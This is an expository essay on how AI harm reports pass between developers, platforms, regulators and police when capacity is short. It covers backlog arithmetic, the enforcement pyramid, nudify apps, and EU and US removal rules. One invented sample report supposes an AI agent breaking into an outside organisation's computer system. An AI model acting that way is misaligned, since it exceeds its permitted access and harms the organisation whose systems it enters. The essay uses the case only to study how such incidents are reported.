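# Tiered escalation of AI harm reports when enforcement capacity is scarce

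## Harm reports, the bodies that receive them, and why capacity runs short

A harm report is a claim that an AI system has caused harm or may soon cause it. Reports come from users, victims, employees of AI companies and outside researchers, and from automated detectors that flag a conversation or an unusual action. A report can go to the company that built the system, the online platform where the harm shows up, a regulator or the police. Each can deal with only some of the reports it receives.

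In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found that 14 did not discuss what should happen after a report is submitted. Thirteen did not specify who would send reports, who would receive them, or both. These gaps matter little until a recipient gets so many reports that it has to choose among them.

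### Harms, near misses and hazards

Harm reports do not match incidents one to one, since fifty people may report the same fake image and another report may describe something that never happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard, in OECD wording quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Other definitions are looser. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts events that nearly caused harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*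 (2026).

Wei and Heim use a finer scale with four stages, which a medical chatbot can illustrate. A tendency to give wrong drug doses is a hazard, meaning a condition in the system that enables it to cause harm. Once the company releases the chatbot to the public, the hazard becomes a hazardous situation. If a user receives a wrong dose and a pharmacist catches it, that is a near miss. If the user takes the dose and falls ill, it is a harm event. This sense of "hazard" is narrower than the OECD's and more useful for sorting reports, because it separates faults that nobody has encountered yet from near misses.

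Near misses are far more common than harms. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses outnumber harm events by up to 300 to 1. We don't know whether AI incidents follow the same proportions. If they do, a body that invites near-miss reports will spend most of its time on cases without a victim. Much of the learning also comes from those cases, because they expose faults before anyone is hurt.

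Regulators must also decide whether separate reports describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and fines. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, the study keeps them separate, because merging them wrongly would erase an incident, while keeping them separate leaves at most a duplicate. For a regulator with a backlog, each duplicate also takes up staff time.

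### Who reports, and to whom

People mostly complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product took it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%, and some told more than one. For AI, that business is usually the company whose app the person was using.

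Software catches many problems before anyone complains, but not all of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that companies may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects unless the people affected report them.

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident (safety, rights or security), how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, how anonymous the reporter is, and what the recipient does afterwards. The policy goal constrains the other six. A system can aim to learn from mistakes or to hold someone accountable for them, and these aims conflict because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their errors. American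 aviation addresses this conflict by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the confidential reporting scheme for pilots and other staff. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway scheme on the same model attracted only 23 of some 800 companies, so copying the design does not guarantee that companies will join.

### The four tiers

A tier is one level in the chain of bodies that handle reports. The first tier is the developer or platform, which normally hears of a problem before any public body does.

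Only the developer can retrain a model, tighten its filters or withdraw it, and the developer also holds the logs of what the system did. A platform can take down content and close accounts, often within hours, but it has no control over a model that another company runs. Most model developers also operate the service their users see, so one firm often fills both roles.

A regulator has powers that neither company has over the other. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can direct a service to remove seriously harmful material, and in some cases it can fine or take legal action against a service that refuses, or against the person who posted the material. It still depends on the company to carry out the removal. The police can search premises, seize devices and arrest people. Account closures and fines are poor substitutes for these powers when a person is about to hurt someone.

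Escalation means passing a report to a higher tier, and skipping a tier means sending the report past it to a higher one. A company makes a referral when it decides to give the police information about a user or an event. Australia already runs a mixed system, in which the starting point depends on the kind of harm and how soon it may get worse. eSafety will investigate the cyberbullying of a child only if someone has first reported the material to the platform, which it says is often the fastest way to get it removed. Victims of image-based abuse (the sharing of an intimate picture without consent, or a threat to share one) can go to eSafety immediately, so long as nobody is blackmailing them. A blackmailed child should go to the national centre against child exploitation, and anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency number.

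### Escalating a report is not escalating a sanction

"Escalation" has an older meaning in the study of regulation that is easy to confuse with the one used here. In Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only when milder ones fail. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it discusses escalating regulatory measures up the pyramid. One regulator deals with one firm throughout, and its response becomes more severe.

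Escalating a report means changing who handles it. eSafety's enforcement policy (2026) groups formal warnings, enforceable undertakings, injunctions, infringement notices and civil penalties under enforcement action, and lists referral to law enforcement separately.

Reports can be escalated without sanctions being escalated, and vice versa. A developer that tells the police about a dangerous user has sent a report to the top tier, but nobody has sanctioned the developer. A regulator that takes a company to court over a missed deadline has gone high up the pyramid of sanctions with a case it has handled itself from the start. The reasons for moving up also differ. A regulator using the pyramid deliberately waits to see how the firm responds to a milder step before taking a harsher one. A report may need to move because its present holder lacks the necessary power, in which case waiting for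 that holder to fail only loses time. From here on, "escalation" on its own refers to reports, and the other kind is called "escalation of sanctions".

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Capacity is the amount of casework a tier can complete in a period, given its staff, skills and powers. If 100 reports reach a regulator each month and its staff can finish 50, the backlog grows by 50 a month, to 300 after six months and 600 after a year. If staff take cases in order of arrival, a report that comes in at the end of that year will wait twelve months before staff reach it. Unless the regulator gets more staff or fewer reports, it can hold the backlog steady only by dropping half of what it receives.

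In general, with *a* arrivals and *c* completed cases a month, where *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog after *t* months is (*a* − *c*) × *t*, and a new report's wait in months is the backlog divided by *c*. Recovery is slow even once capacity exceeds arrivals. If the regulator hires enough people to finish 110 cases a month, the spare capacity of ten cases a month takes five years to clear a backlog of 600. Modest growth in arrivals also speeds up the backlog's growth by a larger proportion. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites research finding that reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. The same rise here would bring in 133 reports a month, and the backlog would grow by 83 a month instead of 50. Longer reports also make the backlog grow faster. If each one takes a quarter more time to process,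 the same staff finish 40 a month instead of 50.

The order in which staff handle reports also matters. With the hospital's proportions, at most one of the first month's 100 reports would concern major harm, and staff who started at the top of the pile would have an even chance of reaching it that month. Staff therefore need triage, which is the sorting of reports by urgency and value.

Schmitz and colleagues note that many government services already run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or legal duties to keep overheads low. They collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which the public's use of AI appeared to have made requests more numerous or more complex. In most of them, people had a chatbot write the text and submitted it themselves. Ten of the cases concerned regulatory complaints. The researchers included a case only if an official or a reputable outside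 source had already blamed AI, and their method cannot show that AI caused the increase or how large its share was.

Data protection regulators are among the bodies that people turn to about AI, and they are under strain, although the complaints they receive cover far more than AI. In Ireland, complaints surged as people used AI to compile them, and the commissioners asked for "something short and to the point" (Brennan, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, 2026). Britain's regulator said it had not received the resources to meet "unprecedented" demand (Civil Service World, *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds*, 2026). Two months earlier, critics had threatened it with legal action and accused it of ignoring thousands of complaints under a new approach to triage, which they likened to a "digital bin" (Computer Weekly, *UK data regulator slammed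 over lack of action on complaints*, 2026).

More reports need not mean more harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that affect the number of reports: how readily people report, how widely they use the system, and how often each use does harm. Reports to a regulator can therefore double while the technology gets safer. Staff still have to read them, which costs money. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed that.

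Companies also run short of capacity. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the large volume of automated alerts forces staff to keep checking which ones are real, and a more sensitive detector adds to that work. Managers also can't always move capacity to where they need it. A regulator with plenty of caseworkers has almost no capacity for a case that depends on an AI agent's logs if nobody there can read them.

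### Five sample reports

Five invented reports show how differently these pressures bear on different harms.

If a chatbot gives a user the wrong drug dose and nobody is hurt, the incident is a near miss. The developer can correct the fault, and the police could add nothing. The incident is worth reporting mainly because other users who ask the same question may get the same wrong answer.

(b) A fake sexual image of a schoolgirl is spreading on a platform. The harm has begun and grows with every copy. The platform can remove the image fastest, a regulator can force a reluctant platform to act, and the police may want to pursue whoever made it. The volume of such images can be extreme. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) cite a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour from the chatbot Grok in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

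(c) A developer's reviewer reads a user's plan for an attack. No harm has occurred, and the danger lies more in the person's intentions than in a fault of the model, so Wei and Heim's stages fit this case poorly. The developer may be the only organisation that knows about the plan. Gomez and colleagues applied eight criteria for international escalation to an incident of this type, a failure to escalate a credible warning sign, and the result was "discard". This meant only that no international response was needed, and did not address whether the local police should have been told.

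(d) An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, has entered an outside organisation's computer system. The organisation may see the intrusion without knowing that an AI was behind it, while the developer has the agent's logs but may not know what damage the agent did.

(e) Thousands of people report mild dependence on a companion chatbot. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a standing condition because it continues at a low level across many people, with no single event to report. They cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These are more serious than mild dependence, but the estimate gives a sense of scale. If a reviewer could assess 50 such users a day, 2,000 reviewers would need five days to assess one week's users.

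Report (a) can stay with the developer for a while without much harm, but (c) may need attention before the afternoon. Escalating every report would bury (c) under thousands of reports like (a) and (e), so the first question is which harms should skip tiers. Companies can also see a regulator's backlog, so the second question is whether a firm will still fix faults and report what it finds if it knows that half of all reports will go unread.

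## The enforcement pyramid and what it assumes

A regulator that can finish only half of its cases needs most firms to obey the rules without having a case brought against them. The enforcement pyramid is the best-known theory of how to achieve this. It deals with sanctions rather than reports, but its supporters claim that it also helps regulators do more with scarce capacity.

### From persuasion to loss of licence

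Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, draw a pyramid with six layers. The regulator first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. If the firm still doesn't comply, the regulator temporarily shuts it down or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence permanently. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement that happens there, so a working pyramid involves a lot of persuasion and very few closures. These steps are only an example. Ayres and Braithwaite think they might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, but not banking.

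The regulator also returns to milder treatment once a firm reforms and repairs the damage (Braithwaite 2005, *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*). Without that reward, a firm halfway up the pyramid would have less reason to give in.

The middle layers matter because a regulator can rarely use its harshest power. If a broadcasting authority's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, it will not use it over a minor breach, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite see the same pattern in criminal trials, where juries refuse to convict when they find the penalty excessive. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator a penalty it can use for each level of misconduct. eSafety's enforcement actions do not include revoking a licence. Where AI developers need no licence, a regulator would need some other severe measure at the top of the pyramid, such as an order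 to withdraw a product.

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself and, if that fails, moves towards detailed commands with automatic punishment. The prospect of tougher rules for everyone gives trade associations a reason to discipline their members.

### The game behind it

The political scientist John Scholz worked out the game theory in 1984, using the example of a factory that emits sulphur. A cooperative regulator overlooks technical breaches, so a willing firm can find cheaper ways of cutting pollution than the rules prescribe. A strict regulator insists on every rule, even after the firm has found a better method. The table shows how much sulphur the firm removes each year and what it pays in compliance costs and penalties.

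| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons, $2m | 125 tons, $4m |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1m | 75 tons, $3m |

If they meet only once, then whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1m by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict. They therefore end up in the bottom right cell, with 75 tons removed and a bill of $3m, although both would have preferred 100 tons and $2m. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

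Repeated meetings can change the result. Under a strategy called tit-for-tat, the regulator cooperates in the first round and then copies the firm's previous move. Over ten rounds, a firm that always complies pays $20m. A firm that always evades pays $1m once and $3m nine times, or $28m in all, and the regulator gets 725 tons instead of 1,000. Evading once and then reforming also costs the firm more than always complying, because it saves $1m in the first round but pays an extra $2m in the next, when the regulator retaliates.

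That calculation depends on the firm expecting to deal with the regulator again. With these figures, the firm risks $2m later to save $1m now, so, ignoring interest, it will comply only if it thinks another encounter is more likely than not. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a pure profit-seeker whom the regulator will never meet again. A large AI developer deals with its regulator repeatedly, but someone who uses an app to make a single fake image may never hear from one.

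The firm must also expect retaliation. If the regulator never retaliates, the firm pays $1m in every round and the regulator is left with 50 tons, its worst result. Ayres and Braithwaite derive this outcome from capture, in which a regulator comes to care so much about the firm's interests that it would rather tolerate evasion than retaliate. A backlog can have the same effect on an honest regulator. Suppose it has the staff to retaliate in only half of the rounds. Persistent evasion then costs the firm an average of $2m a round, the same as compliance, and the firm still pays only $1m in the first round.

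Harsher sanctions can make up for some of the missing staff. If strict enforcement cost an evading firm $9m instead of $3m, evasion would become unprofitable in the long run once the regulator retaliated in more than one round in eight. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's prediction that a taller pyramid keeps more regulatory activity at its base. But a $9m penalty won't deter a firm that doesn't expect the regulator to impose it.

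Firms can also gain by stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin's finding that a rational firm may delay even when the benefits of compliance would exceed its cost, because the firm may negotiate a cheaper deal and can postpone the expense in the meantime. Penalties that rise while the firm delays remove that advantage.

### Why some firms need a different response

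Braithwaite spent years interviewing and observing managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and found that many of them, unlike Scholz's firm, cared about more than money. Some nursing homes made expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Managers who thought of themselves as responsible also resented inspectors who treated them as cheats, and sometimes resisted them. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

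In his later paper Braithwaite matches three kinds of actor to three responses:

- A virtuous actor wants to comply, and the regulator should talk to it. This may include restorative justice, in which an offender works out with the people affected how to repair the harm.
- A rational actor weighs penalties against profits and needs deterrence.
- An incompetent or irrational actor will not respond to either, so the regulator has to take away its ability to do harm.

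Braithwaite's example of incompetence is a nuclear plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. A fine won't provide that knowledge, so the manager has to be removed, and if the whole company is equally incompetent, it should lose its licence.

A chatbot that gives wrong drug doses could come from any of three kinds of developer. One corrects the fault as soon as it hears of it. Another waits until a fine would cost more than the repair. A third tries to correct it but fails because its engineers cannot make the model reliable on medical questions. A larger fine would not help them, and the developer should instead stop the chatbot from answering those questions.

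Regulators seldom know at first which kind of firm they face. Starting at the base of the pyramid lets them find out, but it takes time. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that starting there is wasteful when a regulator already knows that a problem comes mainly from firms that ignore advice. They add that Braithwaite has since moved some way towards this view. He still wants the regulator to negotiate first, but thinks the next step should depend on the firm's motives and competence.

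### Making firms punish themselves

Capacity overload occurs when there are more violations than enforcers can pursue, so each violation carries less risk. Braithwaite argues that agencies under this pressure spread their enforcement thinly while pretending to be consistent. Hardened offenders learn from experience that little will happen to them, and a tax cheat can learn even from an audit how much he can get away with.

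His solution is to have firms do most of the punishing. A firm near the base of the pyramid agrees to compensate victims, do community service or pay for a new compliance system because it expects far worse if it refuses. Punishment then takes few of the regulator's resources, in the words of the 1992 book, "because you are going to help us hurt you". The US Securities and Exchange Commission similarly persuaded the oil company Gulf and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who produced public reports on the companies' misconduct. An AI developer could likewise pay for an outside audit of its safety filters, which would spare the regulator a good deal of work, including some that its own staff may lack the skills to do.

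Self-punishment saves the regulator work only while firms believe it would use the sanctions at the peak of the pyramid. Braithwaite says that the pyramid needs a big stick and that big sticks are expensive. The regulator has to keep enough lawyers and investigators to win a hard case, and managers with a backlog will be tempted to move them to routine work. If a regulator can manage one licence case a year, a single stubborn firm faces a real threat. But if five firms hold out together, four will escape that year, and a firm that expects to be among the four has no reason to punish itself. Concentrating on a few firms at a time may ease this problem, as a later section explains.

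Some regulators bluff about prosecution. Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors in the early 1980s and found that they made prosecution sound inevitable and humiliating, although the actual fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that an image of power can produce cooperation, but they warn that one litigious firm could destroy that image. They also wonder how much it hurt the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal when its own chairman called it "a toothless tiger". Public appeals for money carry the same risk, because regulated companies can read them too. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, announced that it lacked the resources to meet demand.

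The evidence that a strong peak produces cooperation is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found a group that had enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". They admit that the data could not show whether the agencies were good at achieving their goals.

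Later research has not settled the matter. *Responsive regulation in practice* (van der Heijden, 2020) found 30 articles, from an initial 1,012, that directly observed how well the approach performed. They covered 24 cases, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020). The approach did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference, or the result depended on how individual officials applied it or on concurrent reforms. The review also concluded that the approach is likely to work better when an industry knows that its regulator follows through, and that a reputation for softness probably weakens compliance. John Braithwaite's website is more favourable and lists several publications as evidence that the approach is effective. The 24 cases compare whole strategies, so even the successes do not show that self-punishment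 caused them.

### Talking first, even about grave matters

Braithwaite wants regulators to presume that even serious offences start at the bottom of the pyramid, with dialogue, and to override that presumption only for compelling reasons. He applies this to a nuclear plant operator that has flouted its safety duties and put thousands of lives at risk.

His reasons for this are practical. Talking costs little, and it makes a later punishment look fair. An inspector might tell a manager that there will be no penalty this time, but that she will have to shut down the production line if she finds the same fault again. A manager who agrees that this is reasonable will find it hard to call the shutdown unjust. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Ayres and Braithwaite report that in American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely completed a visit without a useful tip-off from a staff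 member. A regulator that relies on harm reports from employees has good reason to want its inspectors to be on friendly terms with them.

Baldwin and Black reply that where a failure could be catastrophic, a regulator may have no time to climb the pyramid layer by layer and may need to go straight to the top. Braithwaite's exception for compelling reasons allows this, so the disagreement is over how often the exception applies. For AI, that depends on the kind of harm, and a later section sets out the cases. Dialogue can also be quick. A regulator can telephone a company within minutes of a report and give it an hour to respond. Dialogue becomes dangerous when there is no deadline for the next step.

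### Objections from practice

Baldwin and Black tested the theory against the work of Britain's environment department, where they carried out fifty interviews in 2005. Fisheries inspectors could check only a very small proportion of boats and landings. They relied on crews to report their own catches, and many crews under-reported. Nobody could tell how many offences went unseen, and the enforcers often had no clear priorities.

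Braithwaite answers that no government can enforce all its laws, and that his theory is useful to weak regulators because it shows them how to focus the resources they have. He would also enlist campaign groups and pay whistleblowers, which the later discussion of limited staff covers. His point about focus is a fair reply on the cost of punishment but a weaker one on detection, because a regulator cannot persuade a firm to address a breach without knowing about it. AI regulators who depend on developers to report their own incidents are in much the same position as the fisheries inspectors.

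Regulators also have aims besides winning one firm's cooperation. Baldwin and Black describe agencies that treat a type of offence harshly because of political or media pressure, however cooperative the offender has been. This undermines the promise that reform earns milder treatment. Ayres and Braithwaite do allow a regulator to make an example of a cheat, but only after patient warnings. They reject vindictive punishment of firms that now comply, because the state would lose its legitimacy.

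The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Baldwin and Black cite, objects on grounds of fairness. A firm that has caused widespread harm can get a light sanction by cooperating, while a stubborn one may be punished severely for a trivial offence. Ayres and Braithwaite want the law to cap the sanction for each offence and to guarantee an appeal to the courts. A cap protects the stubborn firm but does nothing for the cooperative firm's victims, who may feel that an apology and an action plan are poor compensation.

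Moving up one layer at a time is also harder than it looks. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, writes that gradual escalation of sanctions "has proved challenging in many respects". He suggests that practitioners liked the pyramid partly because it gave theoretical support to the professional autonomy they wanted. *Regulatory Frontlines* describes some of the difficulties: inspectors without training apply the steps inconsistently, agencies may pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones, and firms that know little about the rules can experience a move up the pyramid as bullying. The lower steps may also take a lot of work. Baldwin and Black note that British fisheries officers could issue some written warnings only if the evidence would probably have stood up in court. Such a warning takes nearly as much investigation as a prosecution.

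Braithwaite's website presents flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid, and Mascini agrees that the theory contains much more than that diagram. Regulatory Frontlines recommends training inspectors and explaining the approach to firms at the start. Both may well improve results, but they take staff time, and an overloaded regulator has little to spare.

In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) proposes a "Hippocratic principle" for regulators, recalling the doctor's duty to avoid doing harm. He hypothesises that tit-for-tat works best where the law matches people's moral views, meaning that they support what it requires, accept the authority of those who made it, and agree with how it assigns blame. Where these conditions fail, a regulator has less moral support to appeal to, and unnecessary force may provoke resistance. For example, engineers who regard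 near misses as a normal part of testing might find a fine for not reporting one absurd and share less with the regulator afterwards.

Ayres and Braithwaite partly answer this criticism in their 1992 book by telling regulators to use the mildest measure that will work. They cite psychological experiments in which heavy rewards and punishments weakened people's own motivation to behave well. Both sides therefore want restraint, but restraint alone will not persuade people who think the law itself is wrong. Gezelius concludes that regulators also need the institutional capacity to bring law and morality closer together.

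### What carries over to harm reports

Two parts of the theory transfer well. First, a credible next step helps the first tier as much as it helps a regulator. A platform has more reason to deal with a cyberbullying complaint if it expects eSafety to take up any complaint it leaves unresolved. Second, rewards for reform can work. A regulator could check less often on a developer that fixes reported faults promptly, use the staff time elsewhere, and return to closer checks if the same faults reappear.

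The pyramid starts with persuasion, which is too slow for urgent AI harms. A schoolgirl whose fake image is spreading cannot wait while the regulator tries to persuade the platform. The regulator can demand that the platform remove the image at once and, as a separate matter, start at the base of the pyramid to discuss why its moderators were so slow.

The theory also works best when the same agency does both the persuading and the threatening. That agency saves its own money when persuasion succeeds, and it decides whether to go further. But developers, platforms, regulators and the police have separate budgets. A developer can refer a user to the police in one email and create days of police work that it does not pay for. It also cannot promise a victim that the police will act. Baldwin and Black found a similar difficulty with illegal waste dumping in Britain, where the environment department,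 local councils and the police shared enforcement. They argue that when several bodies are involved, firms may not know whose demands to take seriously. A regulator's threat to a platform can be credible even while the police unit responsible for finding the maker of the image has a backlog of its own.

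## What developers and platforms do with a report first

A harm report sent to a developer or platform usually goes through intake, sorting, human review, action, a reply and sometimes an appeal, though companies organise the work differently. Many reports go no further, because people mostly complain to the business they dealt with.

### From intake to appeal

Users report harm by pressing a report button or writing to customer support. AI providers also run automated detectors in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories) check what users type and what the model produces during the conversation. Slower classifiers then recheck what the fast ones flagged. Other programs periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that the fast classifiers missed.

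Outside researchers have a less settled route for reporting problems. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately and delays publication until a fix is ready, often with help from a coordinating centre. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that no comparable centre exists for the misuse of generative AI.

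At the sorting stage, the company discards false alarms and gives each remaining report a severity level, which decides who sees it and how soon. False alarms can take up most of the work. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A detector that catches 90 of these, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, produces about 1,090 flags, of which 8% are real. At five minutes a flag, the company needs 12 reviewers working eight-hour days. Suppose engineers then make the detector more sensitive, so that it catches 99 dangerous conversations but wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. The company now needs 106 reviewers, 94 more than before, to find nine more dangerous conversations a day.

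To check the report of a wrong drug dose, sample report (a), a human reviewer needs to know which version of the model answered and to see the user's whole conversation, because a screenshot may leave out the question that caused the error. For a fake intimate image of an adult, the reviewer must decide whether it shows a real, identifiable person who did not consent. Mai and colleagues found that existing guidance doesn't specify how closely an image must resemble someone. For the schoolgirl in sample report (b), consent is irrelevant because the law never treats a sexual image of a child as consensual.

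A platform can then remove the post and find copies of it with perceptual hashes, compact fingerprints that match visually similar pictures. Developers and platforms can both warn or ban the user, and a few cases also go to the police or a regulator, as the next two sections explain. Finally, the company should tell the person who reported the problem what it decided. That person and the one whose post it removed may both want to appeal, and appeals are one of the few ways a company learns about its reviewers' mistakes.

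### Why the first tier is fast, and when it fails

A company can enforce its own terms of service without proving that anyone broke the law. Regulators have to be more careful. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it makes a final one. The company also already has the logs and controls. A developer that corrects a fault in its model may prevent thousands of later reports, so dealing with most reports at this stage takes the least effort.

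None of this helps if the company cannot fix the harm. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Mai and colleagues note that these developers can no longer see how people use the model, and they cannot filter or withdraw a copy on someone else's machine. Websites that host models have a similar problem. In 2025, one such site, Civitai, banned models that depict real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face, according to reporting cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

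Some companies profit from the harm that victims report. "Nudify" services sell fake nudes made from photos of clothed people, and Mai and colleagues warn that notifying these services "invites evasion rather than remediation". More respectable companies can profit too. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation that found 55 apps capable of digitally undressing women in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. The apps had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, part of which went to Google and Apple. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

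A company may also miss the pattern across reports. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one fake sexual image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while millions of them together would reach 4 or 5. A reviewer who judges each image separately will therefore miss the severity of the combined harm. Pooling reports with the same cause helps, but only if one organisation receives enough of them. If a nudify app's users post their pictures on ten platforms, each platform may see only a handful of complaints that seem unrelated.

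### One image, three companies

Suppose a classmate fed the schoolgirl's yearbook photo into a nudify app and posted the result on a social network. The app's owner is a deployer, meaning a company that offers a product built on an AI model. A third company developed the model.

| Company | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform** | Remove the post and its copies, suspend the account | Stop the app from making another image |
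| **Deployer** | Block nudification in its app, ban the user | Remove the post from the platform |
| **Developer** | Retrain the model, or cut off the app if it runs on the developer's servers | Remove the post, or recall an open-weight model |

Her parents will probably report the image to the platform, because that is where they saw it. If the platform works well, it deletes the post and closes the case. But the app can still make fake nude images of her classmates, and neither the deployer nor the developer knows about the report. The platform may not know which app to tell. Even if it does, Ding and colleagues found that nudify apps don't name the model they use, so the report would probably stop with the deployer, which has a financial reason to ignore it.

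The parents could write to a developer directly, but the developer may be unable to tell whether its model made the image. Some developers put an invisible watermark in every picture their models make. Mai and colleagues say the research is mixed on whether further training of the model can remove these marks. Testing a suspect model by prompting it for the girl's likeness could create new abusive images of her.

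Each company may also have a plausible excuse. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general tool for editing part of a picture, combined with a small add-on file trained on one person's face. Neither is a nudify tool on its own, and each maker can truthfully say its product has innocent uses, even though the two together produce the abuse.

American law does little to settle who is responsible. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on fake intimate images and found that only five explicitly covered technology companies, while the vast majority targeted individuals. Among those five, an Arkansas law lets the attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards, while a Texas law exempts providers of publicly accessible AI applications. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law that bars apps and websites from letting users nudify pictures, but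 it doesn't cover the models behind them. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has sued to block the law, and Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) calls it very badly drafted.

Other firms sometimes have more influence over a nudify service than any of these three. An audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudify websites. In 2025 the largest site for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, closed after a service provider cut it off. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, concludes that action by platforms is necessary but won't be enough unless providers coordinate. A victim is unlikely to know which firm hosts an app, so a platform would help by passing her report on to that firm.

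### Notice, complaint and outside review in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out how companies that host other people's content must handle reports. Anyone can send the company an electronic notice that identifies an item and explains why it is illegal. The company must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and diligent way, and tell the sender the result and how to contest it. If it restricts a post, it must give the poster its reasons. Notices from approved expert bodies, known as trusted flaggers, get priority.

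The Act sets no general deadline in hours for these decisions and relies mainly on liability. A hosting company is not normally liable for what its users post, but it loses that protection if it knows that an item is illegal and fails to act quickly. A sufficiently precise notice can give it that knowledge.

Either side can then challenge the decision through the platform's internal complaint system, free of charge, for at least six months. The platform cannot use software alone to decide these complaints. Anyone still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and charges the user little or nothing. Its decision does not bind the platform, and the user can still go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from both the internal complaint system and outside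 dispute settlement.

This arrangement suits disputes where the harm can wait, such as an account that a platform closed by mistake. Ninety days is far too long for the schoolgirl, who depends almost entirely on the first decision. The process also starts and ends with the host. The rules do not require the platform to notify a developer that only supplies a model to an app.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

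The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to give people a way to request the removal of intimate images published without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. A platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Act applies broadly to websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act also makes publishing such an image a crime.

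The Act has no equivalent of the European right to appeal, so a person whose lawful picture is removed has to rely on whatever procedure the platform offers. Since a platform risks a penalty for acting too slowly and none for removing too much, it has reason to delete doubtful images without much review. But the limit to identical copies can leave altered versions of a harmful image online. If a classmate crops the schoolgirl's picture, her family may have to send another request.

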